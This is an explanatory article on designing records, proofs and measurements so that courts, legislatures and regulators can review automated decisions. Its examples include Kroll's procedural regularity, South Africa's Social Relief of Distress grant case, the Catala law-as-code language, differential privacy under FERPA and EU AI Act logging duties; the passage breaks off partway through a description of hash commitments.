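# Designing technical evidence that lets courts, legislatures and regulators oversee automated decisions

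## Who reviews automated decisions and what they need to see

Software now makes, or largely settles, many decisions that officials and clerks used to make, such as which tax returns to audit, who gets a visa or a loan, and which names to strike from the voter roll. The law has long let people appeal such decisions, judges demand reasons for them, and legislators question ministers about them. But lawmakers and judges designed those checks for human deciders, and Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that they often fail when a computer makes the decision. A judge can ask an official what she intended, but it is unclear what that question would mean for a program. Researchers in computer science and law have therefore been working on technical evidence, meaning records, mathematical proofs and measurements that an outsider can use to establish what a system did.

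Oversight needs to cover the whole *automated decision system*, meaning the software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, together with the procedures around it. Writers on the subject often call all of this an "algorithm", which to a computer scientist is only a well-defined series of steps. The system's *decision policy* is the rule, program or trained model that turns the facts of a case into an outcome. The *operator* is the agency or company that runs the system and must answer for it, and a *reviewer* is anyone entitled to examine it: a court, legislature, regulator, auditor or affected person. Reviewers seldom look at a running system directly. They work from records, proofs, reports and whatever access the operator allows, which together make up the *oversight interface*.

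A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and has the staff to check 2,000 of them for fraud. A secret formula gives each claim a risk score, which is used to pick 1,600 claims for checking. A random draw picks 400 more from the remaining 98,400. Kroll and colleagues give good reasons for both the secrecy and the random draw in the context of tax audits. If cheats knew which signs raise the score, they would avoid them, and the signs would become less useful for detecting fraud. The random draw means that even a claimant who has learned to look harmless faces some risk of a check, here about 1 in 246.

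Suppose the agency withholds a claimant's money for six weeks while an inspector goes through her bank statements. She wants to know whether the agency treated her like everyone else or someone there singled her out. If she sues, the court will ask which facts the agency used in her case, what rule it applied to them, and whether the law allowed that. A regulator wants to know whether the agency complied across all 100,000 claims, including whether it used one version of the score throughout the year and whether the score disadvantages some groups more than others. The legislature that passed the benefits act has to decide whether the act works, so it wants totals, such as the fraud found, the money recovered and the number of honest people delayed.

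An answer to one of these reviewers is often useless to another. For example, the claimant's complete case file contains no error rates, and she cannot learn from a table of error rates why the inspector came. Kroll and colleagues add that if individuals can only examine their own decisions and there is no other oversight, departures from the rule in someone's favour stay hidden, because people don't complain about payments they should not have had. Discrimination also stays hidden, since detecting it requires comparing many people.

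### Why publishing the code does not settle the matter

For about twenty years before the 2017 article, legal scholars had called for more transparency in automated decisions. The most obvious way to provide it is to publish the source code, the text that programmers write. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the code is often neither sufficient nor necessary.

Code is hard to read, even for experts. The Heartbleed flaw, a common programming error that endangered most internet users, passed an open-source review and remained in publicly available code for two years. Commercial tools designed to find that type of error also missed it. In machine learning, a program derives its rule from past data. A reviewer may be able to read the code easily but learn little from it, because it contains the learning method and not the resulting rule. Some systems also change their rule after every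 decision, so any disclosure is out of date as soon as it is published.

A more basic problem is that the claimant could read all of the agency's software and still not know whether the agency ran it on her claim. Random selection makes this worse, because if a program draws 400 names at random, every possible list of 400 is consistent with the code. An official with a grudge could rerun the draw until the name they wanted came up, and a computer can run thousands of draws in minutes.

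Publication can also help cheats, expose private data or give away a lender's trade secrets. These objections carry more weight because accountability does not always require disclosure. An operator can prove particular facts about a file without showing the file. The simplest tool is a commitment, a short published code that fixes a file's contents without revealing them, much like a sealed envelope. If the agency publishes a commitment to its scoring formula in January and a court orders it to produce the formula in November, the court can confirm that nobody altered it in between, while the public learns nothing about the formula. A commitment does not by itself stop the agency from committing to a meaningless file or refusing to produce the file later. Kroll and colleagues grant that full or partial disclosure helps in many cases.

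Auditors can also test a system without examining its code, by feeding in cases and comparing the results. This method has worked well outside computing. Testers who bargained for cars with the same strategy showed that dealers quoted women and minorities worse prices than white men. For software, Kroll and colleagues consider it the least powerful of the available methods. One reason is the number of possible inputs. A claim form with only thirty yes-or-no questions allows more than a billion sets of answers, so an auditor who tries 10,000 of them has covered about one in 100,000. The system may treat an untested case differently from a tested one that is nearly identical.

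Testing a system from outside also leaves the cause of its behavior unclear. In an online advertising experiment cited in the article, researchers showed that changing a user's stated gender changed which advertisements for high-paying jobs the user saw. They could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result held beyond their own data. A system may also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's engine software was designed to do during emissions testing. An auditor who can see the code can test the system much more effectively. For example, if the code treats all incomes below some threshold alike, a single test covers all of those incomes.

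Even full access has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem (1953) states that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given nontrivial property of behaviour. The theorem rules out a general method, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular program has the property, even if the program was written years ago. Kroll and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they conclude from the theorem that observers can never be certain a system has a desired property unless its designers built it to guarantee that property. Their own article lists techniques for analysing existing code. Designing software with proofs in mind is still good advice, because proofs are far easier to get when the programmers planned for them.

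### Preparing the evidence before the first decision

That advice grew out of a mismatch between how computer scientists and legislators work. Kroll (2015), in *Accountable Algorithms*, a Princeton doctoral dissertation, observes that computer scientists ask for an exact specification of what a system must do and then enforce it. Legislators often leave a law vague on purpose, and people argue afterwards, in court or in the legislature, about what it allows. Kroll also argues that any rule, cryptographic or not, has force only so far as people follow it, out of habit or fear of punishment, whereas computer scientists tend to treat a failed automated check as final.

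Kroll therefore argues in the dissertation that cryptography should guarantee the properties that can be proved, and supply the information that political, legal or social oversight needs for the rest. Kroll applied this idea in two systems. One enforces a judge's warrant, so that an investigator can open only the records the judge has allowed, and a disinterested third party can confirm this. The other combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An operator can use this system to show that it followed a decision policy while keeping all or part of the policy secret.

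Kroll then developed the argument with six co-authors from computer science, law and policy. *Accountable Algorithms*, a short statement for a conference at Yale Law School, attributes the weak governance of automated decisions largely to methods that suit human decision-makers but translate badly to computers (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016). The long 2017 article notes that engineers have strong tools for establishing, before a system goes into use, that it works as designed, while courts and legislatures mostly act after decisions are made. It proposes using the engineers' tools early so that the later review can function. If the benefits agency did not keep the version of the score it used in March, for example, a court order in November cannot recover it.

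The property that the article develops most fully is *procedural regularity*: an announced rule, fixed in advance, applied in the same way to every case. Technical tools can secure four parts of it:

- The operator used the same policy for each decision.
- The operator had specified the policy completely, and reliably recorded that choice, before it knew whose cases would come up.
- The policy and the inputs of a case are enough to reproduce the decision.
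- Where a decision depends on chance, no interested party controls the random input.

The agency can announce its rule without making every detail public. It can say that a score picks 1,600 claims and a random draw picks 400, and keep the formula sealed, provided that it can later show which formula it used. Kroll and colleagues connect this idea with due process in American constitutional law, and with an 1894 Supreme Court decision that turned on whether general rules, or rules made for one person, had governed the plaintiff's rights. They illustrate it with a redesign of the American diversity visa lottery.

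The article states that applying a policy consistently does not make it good. An agency that refused every claimant born on a Tuesday would still satisfy procedural regularity. The property is useful partly as a first step, because examining a policy for discrimination achieves little if nobody can establish that the operator used that policy.

*Trust* is people's reliance on a system, and *trustworthiness* is whether the system deserves it. Evidence of this kind bears on trustworthiness. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, was used on patients on the basis of its manufacturer's claims. A software fault let it give unsafe doses, which led to six accidents and three deaths. Overconfident engineers and operators failed to recognise the problem even after several of the accidents. People can also distrust a system that deserves their trust. The benefits agency could run an honest draw,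 and a claimant selected two years in a row might never believe it was honest. Kroll, in a talk also called *Accountable Algorithms*, suggests that the evidence can help the subjects of decisions trust the process. Only experiments can test this prediction about people.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

A dispute over a South African welfare grant shows what reviewers lack when nobody has prepared evidence for them. The government created the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. It paid R350 a month, since raised to R370 (about US$23). More than 16 million people benefited in the early stages, according to the Pretoria High Court's judgment in the dispute, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025).

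New regulations in April 2022 made applications online-only and expanded the role of automated checks. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) compared each applicant with government databases, including those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also had banks report deposits into the applicant's account. SASSA refused the grant if the month's deposits exceeded the income threshold. If the bank check and the databases disagreed, SASSA relied on the bank check.

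Figures in the judgment show that applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million between March and April 2022, while approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. SASSA approved about 69 per cent of applications in both months, so most of the drop in approvals came from people who no longer applied. Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, attributes the longer fall, from 16 million people at the start to 5.6 million, to the updated digital process. The online-only rule may have kept many people from applying, but the same regulations also cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, and others may not have applied because they no longer qualified. The totals alone are not enough to separate these causes. A settlement in another case later raised the threshold to R624, and in March 2023 SASSA approved 8.3 million of 14 million applications, or 59 per cent. The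 government's own estimate of the number of people in need was 18.3 million.

In July 2023, the Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, went to court, arguing that the checks excluded people entitled to the grant. The National Treasury answered that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud and mistaken payments, that no other method verifies income as reliably as checking bank accounts, and that appeals would correct the errors. But the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, and the government conceded in court that this made appeals too narrow.

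Judge Leonard Twala ruled against the government on 23 January 2025. He accepted that public money needs safeguards and had no objection to the application form asking how people supported themselves, but he rejected the checks. Both sides agreed that the databases were out of date, and Twala thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to correct the government's records. The bank check, which he described as "fully automated", counted every deposit as income, including money held for somebody else. The judgment defines "income" as money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Twala declared the provisions for both checks invalid, along with the online-only rule and the bar on new evidence. He also found that the government had used the checks to reduce the number of recipients and save money.

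Proof of procedural regularity would have done little for the government here, because the main complaint was about the rule itself. A flawless proof that SASSA had applied the threshold to everyone's deposits in the same way would have confirmed that complaint. The lawyers on both sides understood well enough what the bank check did, so secrecy was not the difficulty either. The court lacked a good count of wrongful refusals. The applicants relied on a research report of October 2021, which put false rejections at 35 per cent, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate predates the April 2022 regulations, so it cannot measure how the checks operated afterwards. The judgment cites no count by SASSA. If officials had investigated a random sample of a few hundred refusals by hand, both sides would have had a figure to argue from.

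Parliament had a similar problem. Each month, 10 to 15 per cent of approved recipients did not get their money. In September 2023 SASSA told Parliament that people had failed to supply new bank details, and the applicants objected that it could not say how many. Twala ordered SASSA to investigate the delays and produce a plan within four months. On the wider policy, he drew on an earlier Constitutional Court decision about water supply, which requires a government defending a social policy to disclose its research, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. A record of how the software ran would provide only a small part of this information.

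The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the applicants pointed to a 33 per cent error rate in the databases and a 99 per cent rejection rate for appeals. The appeals figure is hard to interpret because an appeal that admits no new evidence will tend to repeat the original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. Damons (2026), in *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, reports that the judges asked whether online applications shut out people without phones or internet access, and that the Treasury warned the High Court's order could cost up to R139 billion a year.

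The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026), published that day. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The Department of Social Development has a permanent income support policy ready for Cabinet, but it is waiting for the judgment at the Treasury's insistence.

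## Turning a legal requirement into a claim that can be checked

South Africa's grant was for people below an income threshold, and the government measured income as the total of a month's bank deposits. A computer can compare that total with the threshold without error, but the Pretoria High Court held that deposits are not the same as income. The first step in designing evidence is therefore to write a *specification*, an exact statement of what the system must do, and check that it matches the law. This is difficult when legislators use terms that nobody can compute.

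### Why legislators leave terms open

Programmers tend to define a bug as any departure from the specification, but Kroll and colleagues warn them that no legislature will give them a complete specification. American telecommunications law, for example, requires a phone company to get the "approval of the customer" before using certain customer data, but does not define approval.

Politics is one cause of such vagueness. Legislators who back conflicting proposals may still vote together for a general bill that could cover all of them, and they have to drop any detail that draws enough objections to block the bill. Legislators also cannot foresee every case. Kroll and colleagues contrast the US Constitution, whose general provisions still apply after two centuries of change, with the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The act's drafters wrote detailed rules when people kept records on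 their own computers, and those rules fit badly now that service providers hold most records. Sometimes legislators understand a problem but don't know the best remedy, so they leave room for experiment. American courts then settle what the vague words mean one dispute at a time, and their rulings bind later courts.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that programmers should make systems "reviewable, not just compliant". The difference matters when a court changes how a law is interpreted. Suppose the benefits act forbids the agency to withhold money during a fraud check if this would cause "undue hardship", and the agency decides that hardship means having savings of less than one month's rent. A compliant system applies that test correctly to all 2,000 checked claims. A court then rules in November that debts count as well. The agency can rerun the 2,000 cases under the court's interpretation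 if the system stored each claimant's savings, rent and debts, along with the version of the test. With only the words "no hardship" on record, nobody can tell which claimants the ruling affects.

This works only for facts the agency collected. Officials have to guess in advance which facts a court might care about, and collecting more facts intrudes further on claimants' privacy.

Kroll and colleagues also have advice for lawmakers, whose vague wording does more harm once software applies it. Many clerks and judges used to interpret a vague term, each in a few cases. Now a programmer may interpret it for everyone, for as long as the agency runs the software. Kroll and colleagues do not want programmers to do this, since voters cannot hold programmers to account and programmers rarely know the policy field. They suggest that administrative agencies publish guidance for developers and work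 out with them which properties the software should have and be able to prove.

Laws written for uncertain conditions could give the software an expiry date, which would force a periodic review. Kroll and colleagues admit in a footnote that such dates may change little, because people tend to keep what they already have. An agency that wants to experiment could run several programs side by side.

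Their most useful suggestion for drafters is to put narrow rules inside a broad standard. A speed limit is a rule, while "drive at a speed reasonable for the conditions" is a standard. The benefits act could keep "undue hardship" as its standard and add two rules: an officer must record reasons before withholding money, and a second officer must approve any delay beyond 30 days. An auditor can check both rules without deciding what hardship means.

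None of this removes the political stalemate. Legislators who could not agree on hardship may not agree on the 30 days either, and agency guidance moves the choice to unelected officials. But legislators can question published guidance and claimants can challenge it in court, while an interpretation that appears only in code may go unnoticed for years.

### Three kinds of requirement

Some legal terms can be written as an exact statement that is either true or false of the system. Others can be written as a measurement, for which someone has to choose a threshold. The rest need judgement, and evidence can show only that a person with the relevant facts made the judgement at the right time. The table applies these categories to six phrases from the invented benefits act.

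| Kind | Legal words | Checkable claim | Evidence | Left for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | "select 400 further claims at random" | Each of the 98,400 claims that the score did not pick had the same chance of selection | Records of the draw, with random numbers that the agency could not control | Whether every claim that belonged in the draw was in it |
| Exact statement | "shall not take ethnic origin into account" | The scoring formula has no input for ethnic origin | A commitment to the formula, and a zero-knowledge proof or an examiner's report on its inputs | Whether another input, such as postcode, acts as a substitute |
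| Measurement | "shall complete checks promptly" | At least 95 per cent of the 2,000 checks end within 30 days | Start and end dates of every check | Whether 30 days and 95 per cent are acceptable |
| Measurement | "a reliable method of selection" | Fraud is at least five times as common among the 1,600 claims picked by score as among the 400 picked at random | Inspectors' findings in all 2,000 checks | Whether five times is enough, and whether inspectors treated both groups alike |
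| Judgement | "reasonable grounds for suspicion" | An officer recorded the grounds before withholding money | The case file, with reliable dates | Whether the grounds were reasonable |
| Judgement | "undue hardship" | An officer looked at the claimant's rent, savings and debts before withholding money | The case file and the documents the officer used | Whether the hardship was undue |

Whether the agency passes depends on the thresholds. The claimant whose money it withheld for six weeks (42 days) waited too long under a 30-day limit but not under a 45-day limit, and no measurement can determine which limit is right. The 95 per cent threshold also lets the agency pass when 100 of the 2,000 claimants wait longer than 30 days. A regulator may accept that, but the claimant may be one of the 100, and she will want to know whether "promptly" gave her an individual right.

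Deciding which kind a phrase belongs to is also a legal question. If the ban on considering ethnic origin covers only the formula's inputs, the agency can prove compliance exactly. If it also covers inputs that stand in for ethnic origin, someone has to measure their effect and choose a limit. An operator has a reason to prefer the first reading, since it is easier to satisfy and takes less work to prove. Reviewers should ask who chose the reading, and on what legal advice, before they look at the proof.

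### Writing tax and benefit law as code

Tax and benefit law seems best suited to exact statements, because much of it already describes a calculation. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) argues that tools from the study of programming languages can help with legal problems. One such tool is Catala, a language that researchers at the French institute Inria and at Microsoft developed with lawyers. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes the language as intended for law with well-defined terms and little need for human judgement, such as taxes, family benefits and pensions.

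Even this law is hard to program, because statutes usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later. The main example in the Catala article is section 121 of the US tax code, on profit from selling a home. Paragraph (a) exempts the profit if the seller owned the home and lived in it for two of the previous five years. Paragraph (b) caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. If a single seller meets the conditions in paragraph (a) and makes a profit of $300,000, a program that implemented only that paragraph would tax none of it. Under paragraph (b), she owes tax on $50,000, or on the full $300,000 if she used the exemption 18 months earlier.

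Catala lets the programmer keep the order of the statute. It uses *default logic*, in which a rule has a condition, a conclusion and a list of exceptions that block the conclusion. When several rules apply, priorities among them determine which one prevails. If two rules give a value for the same amount and neither has priority, Catala reports an error and points to both places in the text. The programmer may have made a mistake, or the legislature may have left a conflict in the law.

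To translate the law on a benefit into the programming language Catala, a team first gathers the relevant statutes, executive orders and past cases, then adds code to them article by article, according to Catala's entry in the package directory of OCaml, another programming language. The code appears beside the legal text it translates, and Catala can print the two together for lawyers to read. Merigoux and colleagues expect a programmer to write the code while a lawyer sits with the programmer and checks each piece.

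This departs from French administrative practice, in which legal departments write a specification in ordinary French and programmers code from it, often without looking at the statute. Staff at one French administration told Merigoux and colleagues that the specification was often ambiguous or incomplete, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Budget limits also reduced the number and quality of the lawyers' test cases.

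Merigoux and colleagues tried the method on French family benefits, which depend on the number of children, household income and place of residence. The rules fill 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The Catala version came to about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. The team ran test cases through it and through the government's online simulator, and the results matched. They then read the simulator's public source code and found that it wrongly applied the benefit's income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The simulator's maintainers corrected the error.

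The test cases had missed the error, which supports the argument in *Accountable Algorithms* that testing from outside is weak. The team found it by translating every article themselves and comparing their version with the code. But the simulator only gives families an estimate, so the error does not show that anyone received the wrong payment.

Merigoux and colleagues also used a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, to show that the core steps in compiling Catala code into an ordinary program preserve the code's meaning. In the process, they found that the theorem they had first hoped to prove was false and had to replace it. According to COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, Catala's designers aim for "semantic equivalence with the law itself". A proof about the compiler can't establish that equivalence because it starts from the Catala code, so a lawyer still has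 to read the code next to the statute and decide whether the two agree.

Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers can check code against a statute, using 18 law students who had never programmed. After a short introduction, the students spent ten minutes reading the code for the first paragraph of section 121 and answered a questionnaire. They answered it again after 15 minutes of questions with the researchers. The researchers had planted a mistake in the code, changing a "less than or equal to" sign to "greater than or equal to". In the second round, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of the seven had missed the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues find this result very encouraging for a two-hour session. The students were French and were reading American tax law, so specialists would probably do better, but a lawyer's signature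 on the code is weak evidence unless somebody has tested how many planted errors that lawyer finds.

The work is slow but feasible. Four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers covered about 15 per cent of section 121, including its most difficult exceptions. At that rate, the whole section would take about 53 hours.

French housing benefit is a much larger target. According to slides by Merigoux (2022), it costs about €18 billion a year and goes to more than 5.5 million recipients, and the government has published 80 pages on how to calculate it, with six modes and many exceptional cases. Catala's designers want agencies to use the language for actual payments, but in October 2022 the national family benefits fund was calculating housing benefit on its own system, CRISTAL.

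### An experiment with a bankruptcy statute

Catala's designers are specialists who spent years on the problem. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) studied how people without that experience turn law into software. They recruited six law students and 19 computer scientists (advanced students or recent graduates) and divided them into 15 teams. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool where people answer questions about their debts and learn which ones bankruptcy will not cancel.

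The teams all worked from the same short extract of the US Bankruptcy Code. Under it, bankruptcy does not cancel debts from fraud, or child support and similar family obligations. It also does not cancel student loans, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so a person who owes both child support and a student loan must still pay the child support but may be able to have the loan cancelled.

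Only two of the 15 tools got this rule right, although much of the scholarship that Escher and colleagues set out to test assumes that rules this definite are easy to turn into code. Some tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user mentioned child support, so the user never learned about possible relief from a student loan. Several teams thought that a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school, and some of them built this into their tools. One participant remarked that this reading did not seem right but seemed to be what the text meant.

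One of the six teams with a law student produced a correct tool, compared with one of the nine without. Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not reduce the error rate, but the numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion either way. Even if a law student raised a team's chance of success to one half, there would be about a one in nine chance that no more than one of six such teams produced a correct tool. The results make it unlikely that adding a lawyer is enough on its own.

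The recordings are more informative than the error rates. Most of the law students understood the statute, but the outlines and flowcharts they gave the computer scientists did not cover people with several kinds of debt. The computer scientists treated these documents as the specification. When one law student noticed that a tool jumped to the wrong question, the partner replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and the team did not change the tool. In half of these teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program's files fitted together, read court decisions aloud, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code.

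Better testing would have caught most of these mistakes. Three kinds of debt, each present or absent, make eight combinations, so a lawyer could have written down the right answer for each before anyone started programming. The benefits agency could do the same for its simpler rules. For rules with too many combinations, it could have two teams translate the law into code separately and run both programs on the same thousand claims. Wherever the programs disagree, either a team has made a mistake or the law is unclear, and lawyers should look at the case. *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment, in which several legally trained people encoded provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, and proposes a method for validating such code.

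"Undue hardship" caused a different kind of failure. No team of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Six of the nine tools simply asked users whether repayment would cause undue hardship. Two took a definition from disability law, and one dropped the exception and therefore told everyone with a student loan that they had to repay it.

All six law students saw the ambiguity, and five of their teams resolved it by making the courts' tests stricter. Most American courts ask, among other things, whether repayment would leave the debtor without a "minimal" standard of living. Many of the law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, because a computer can compare an income with a number. But courts have cancelled the loans of people above the poverty line, and they allow debtors small comforts such as keeping a pet. The sixth team's tool sent users to a lawyer, which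 was probably the best answer because it left the judgement to someone qualified to make it.

Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case, but none of the law students would have.

Escher and colleagues caution against applying these results to large companies with long timelines and experienced staff. The sessions averaged about three hours, and the teams did not have to follow professional testing standards. The experiment took place in 2021, so it does not show how teams would do with current AI coding tools. The shift towards stricter rules still deserves further study, because when a benefits agency replaces a vague protection with a number, it harms the people whom a judge would have helped but the number excludes.

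### Whether a formal model can stand in for a legal principle

Some researchers in computer science and technology policy think careless translation does not fully explain the difficulty. They argue that the rule of law contains both rules and principles. A rule gives a definite answer once the facts are known, while a principle expresses an important value, and no formal procedure can settle how it applies. Engineers prefer rules, while policymakers are used to applying principles to particular situations. In the disputes over copy protection and police access to encrypted messages, both sides appealed to the rule of law but meant different parts of it. The researchers describe the two positions as nearly incommensurable, meaning that there is almost no common standard for comparing them.

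Copy protection illustrates the problem. American copyright law permits "fair use", which depends on the purpose of the copy, its effect on the market and other circumstances. A digital lock on a film blocks both a pirate and a film teacher whose copying may be fair use, and even a more sophisticated lock would need someone to decide what is fair.

Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, show that a formal claim can sometimes satisfy a vague law without settling what the law means. They studied the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), which restricts the release of "personally identifiable information" from American students' education records. The scope of that term depends on context and changes with technology. Official guidance concentrates on records about individuals and gives little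 help with statistics about groups, so a school that wants to publish average grades has trouble knowing whether it complies.

The mathematical side of their argument is *differential privacy*, a property of a computation that adds random noise to its results. Let *M* be the computation, and let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that differ only in one student's record. *M* is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set *S* of possible results,

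Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *S*].

When ε is small, the published results would have been almost as likely without that student's record, so they reveal little about the student.

Nissim and colleagues connect this to the act by describing the law's privacy standard as a game. An attacker with some background knowledge sees the published statistics and tries to work out a private fact about a student. Even without the statistics, the attacker would sometimes succeed through background knowledge or luck. The school meets the standard if publication raises the attacker's chance of success only slightly above this baseline. Nissim and colleagues make the assumption that is hardest on the school wherever lawyers could disagree about a detail, such as how much the attacker knows. They then prove that a differentially private computation meets the standard, so a school that uses one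 still complies if a court reads the law more leniently.

Nissim and colleagues claim only that differential privacy satisfies a large class of reasonable readings of the act, and that other methods might satisfy it too. Their proof also doesn't set a value for ε. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of guessing that a student failed mathematics from statistics that leave out her record. With ε = 0.1, including her record can raise this to at most 22.1 per cent. With ε = 1, the limit is about 54 per cent. The theorem holds for both values, but few parents would consider ε = 1 private. In effect, the proof turns a requirement that seemed to need judgement into a measurement, but someone still has to decide how large ε may be.

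A 2025 lecture from OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, sets out steps for modelling a legal concept mathematically: choose the concept, analyse it as lawyers would, build the model, check it against the legal analysis, and only then compare it with a technical definition. The lecture covers FERPA and the idea of "singling out" a person in European data protection law. *Decrypting legal dilemmas* (Scheffler, 2021) formally defines an American doctrine that bears on whether courts can force people to decrypt their devices, and uses the definition to examine Supreme Court and appeals court decisions. Comparing a model with decided cases is a good safeguard because a lawyer who cannot follow the mathematics can still see whether the model gives the result the judges reached.

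The incommensurability objection is right that a model cannot replace a principle, and a court could reject the FERPA game whatever has been proved about it. But the objection does not rule out a formal claim strict enough to satisfy every reading a court is likely to adopt. The approach of Nissim and colleagues requires a safe direction in which to err. In their case, adding more noise protects students but makes the statistics less accurate, which a school can often accept.

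The benefits agency has no such direction for "undue hardship". It could promise never to withhold money from anyone with less than two months' rent in savings, which would probably satisfy most readings of the hardship clause. But cheats would learn to keep their savings low, and the agency would fail in its duty to protect public money. If it withheld money too readily, honest claimants would miss their rent. An officer has to weigh hardship against protecting public money in each case, and the specification should require the agency to record what the officer knew and why they made the decision.

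## Keeping a record that a reviewer can rely on

A judge may not see an officer's notes on a hardship decision until a year or two later. By then the officer may have left, the agency may have replaced the scoring formula, and the agency will be trying to win a lawsuit. The judge needs notes that cover the right things and some assurance that nobody rewrote them after the claimant complained.

### What to record for each decision

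Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, take their list of what to record from English administrative law. Under that law, a judge usually reviews how an official reached a decision rather than whether the outcome was right. The judge asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, had the facts right, and did not leave the whole decision to someone else. A court can ask most of these questions about an automated decision without understanding how the model works. The court needs to see which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, and the inputs and outputs in the claimant's case.

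The framework divides the life of a system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The commissioning papers are easy to overlook, but they include the contract with the supplier. An Australian applicant could not find out how software calculated rental subsidies because another company owned the software and protected it as intellectual property. A contract requiring the supplier to provide information might have prevented this. Cobbe and colleagues also note that records are often missing because nobody thought to keep them, which they call "unwitting opacity".

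For each decision, they recommend keeping the inputs, outputs, time stamps, software versions, and a record of what staff saw and did. The table shows these items for one claim at the benefits agency and adds the random values used in its draw.

| Item | What the agency stores | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | The exact formula, its cut-off score and the software that ran it | Rerun the score |
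| Inputs | Every fact used, with its source and the date the agency obtained it | Look for wrong, outdated or forbidden facts |
| Random values | The numbers behind the draw of 400, and where they came from | Repeat the draw |
| Output | The risk score, and whether the score, the draw or neither picked the claim | Compare it with the rerun |
| Time | When the claim arrived, when the score ran and when payment stopped | Check the order of events and any deadlines |
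| Human action | Who acted, what their screen showed, what they changed and why | Judge whether a person really decided |

The agency needs this record for all 100,000 claims, because a reviewer cannot test the draw or compare groups of claimants from the 2,000 checked claims alone.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. If the manual tells officers to read a claimant's bank statements before stopping her payments, the record should show whether and when the officer opened them.

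They also warn against recording everything. Reviewers cannot find much in an enormous file, and detailed data about poor or vulnerable people could leak or attract police interest. They say records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will review them. They leave each organisation to apply this test, so an operator with something to hide could call an awkward record disproportionate. Having a regulator set the minimum would be safer.

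### The European Union's logging duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a low minimum of this kind. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. It would probably cover the agency's risk score if a machine-learning model produced the score, since payments stop during a check.

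These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The official text on EUR-Lex gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reasons given in the regulation are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The logging articles are not among the changes listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

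A supplier that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. The 2024 text set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for these older systems if they are intended for public authorities.

Even when the duties apply, a compliant log may not be enough for a court. Article 12 requires logs to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It lists particular items only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where the log must include the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. Operators do not have to show that they have not edited the log. Six months is also a short time to keep it. If the agency stops a claimant's money in March and a court asks for the log in November, the agency may already have lawfully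 deleted it. The court could still read the technical documentation, which suppliers must keep for ten years.

### Sealing a file with a commitment

A reviewer who receives a file from the agency's own archive has to trust everyone who could have edited it. Cobbe and colleagues leave open how to verify the integrity of records. Cryptographers have a good answer in the commitment, which the agency could use for its scoring formula as follows:

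1. The agency takes the file *m* that contains the formula and generates a random value *r* of 32 bytes.
2. It computes *c* = *H*(*r* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means joining the two together and *H* is a hash function. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 32 bytes, and changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different result.
3. It publishes *c* in the official gazette in January and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
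4. In November, a court orders the agency to produce the formula. The agency hands over *r* and *m*, and the court's expert computes the hash and compares it with the gazette.

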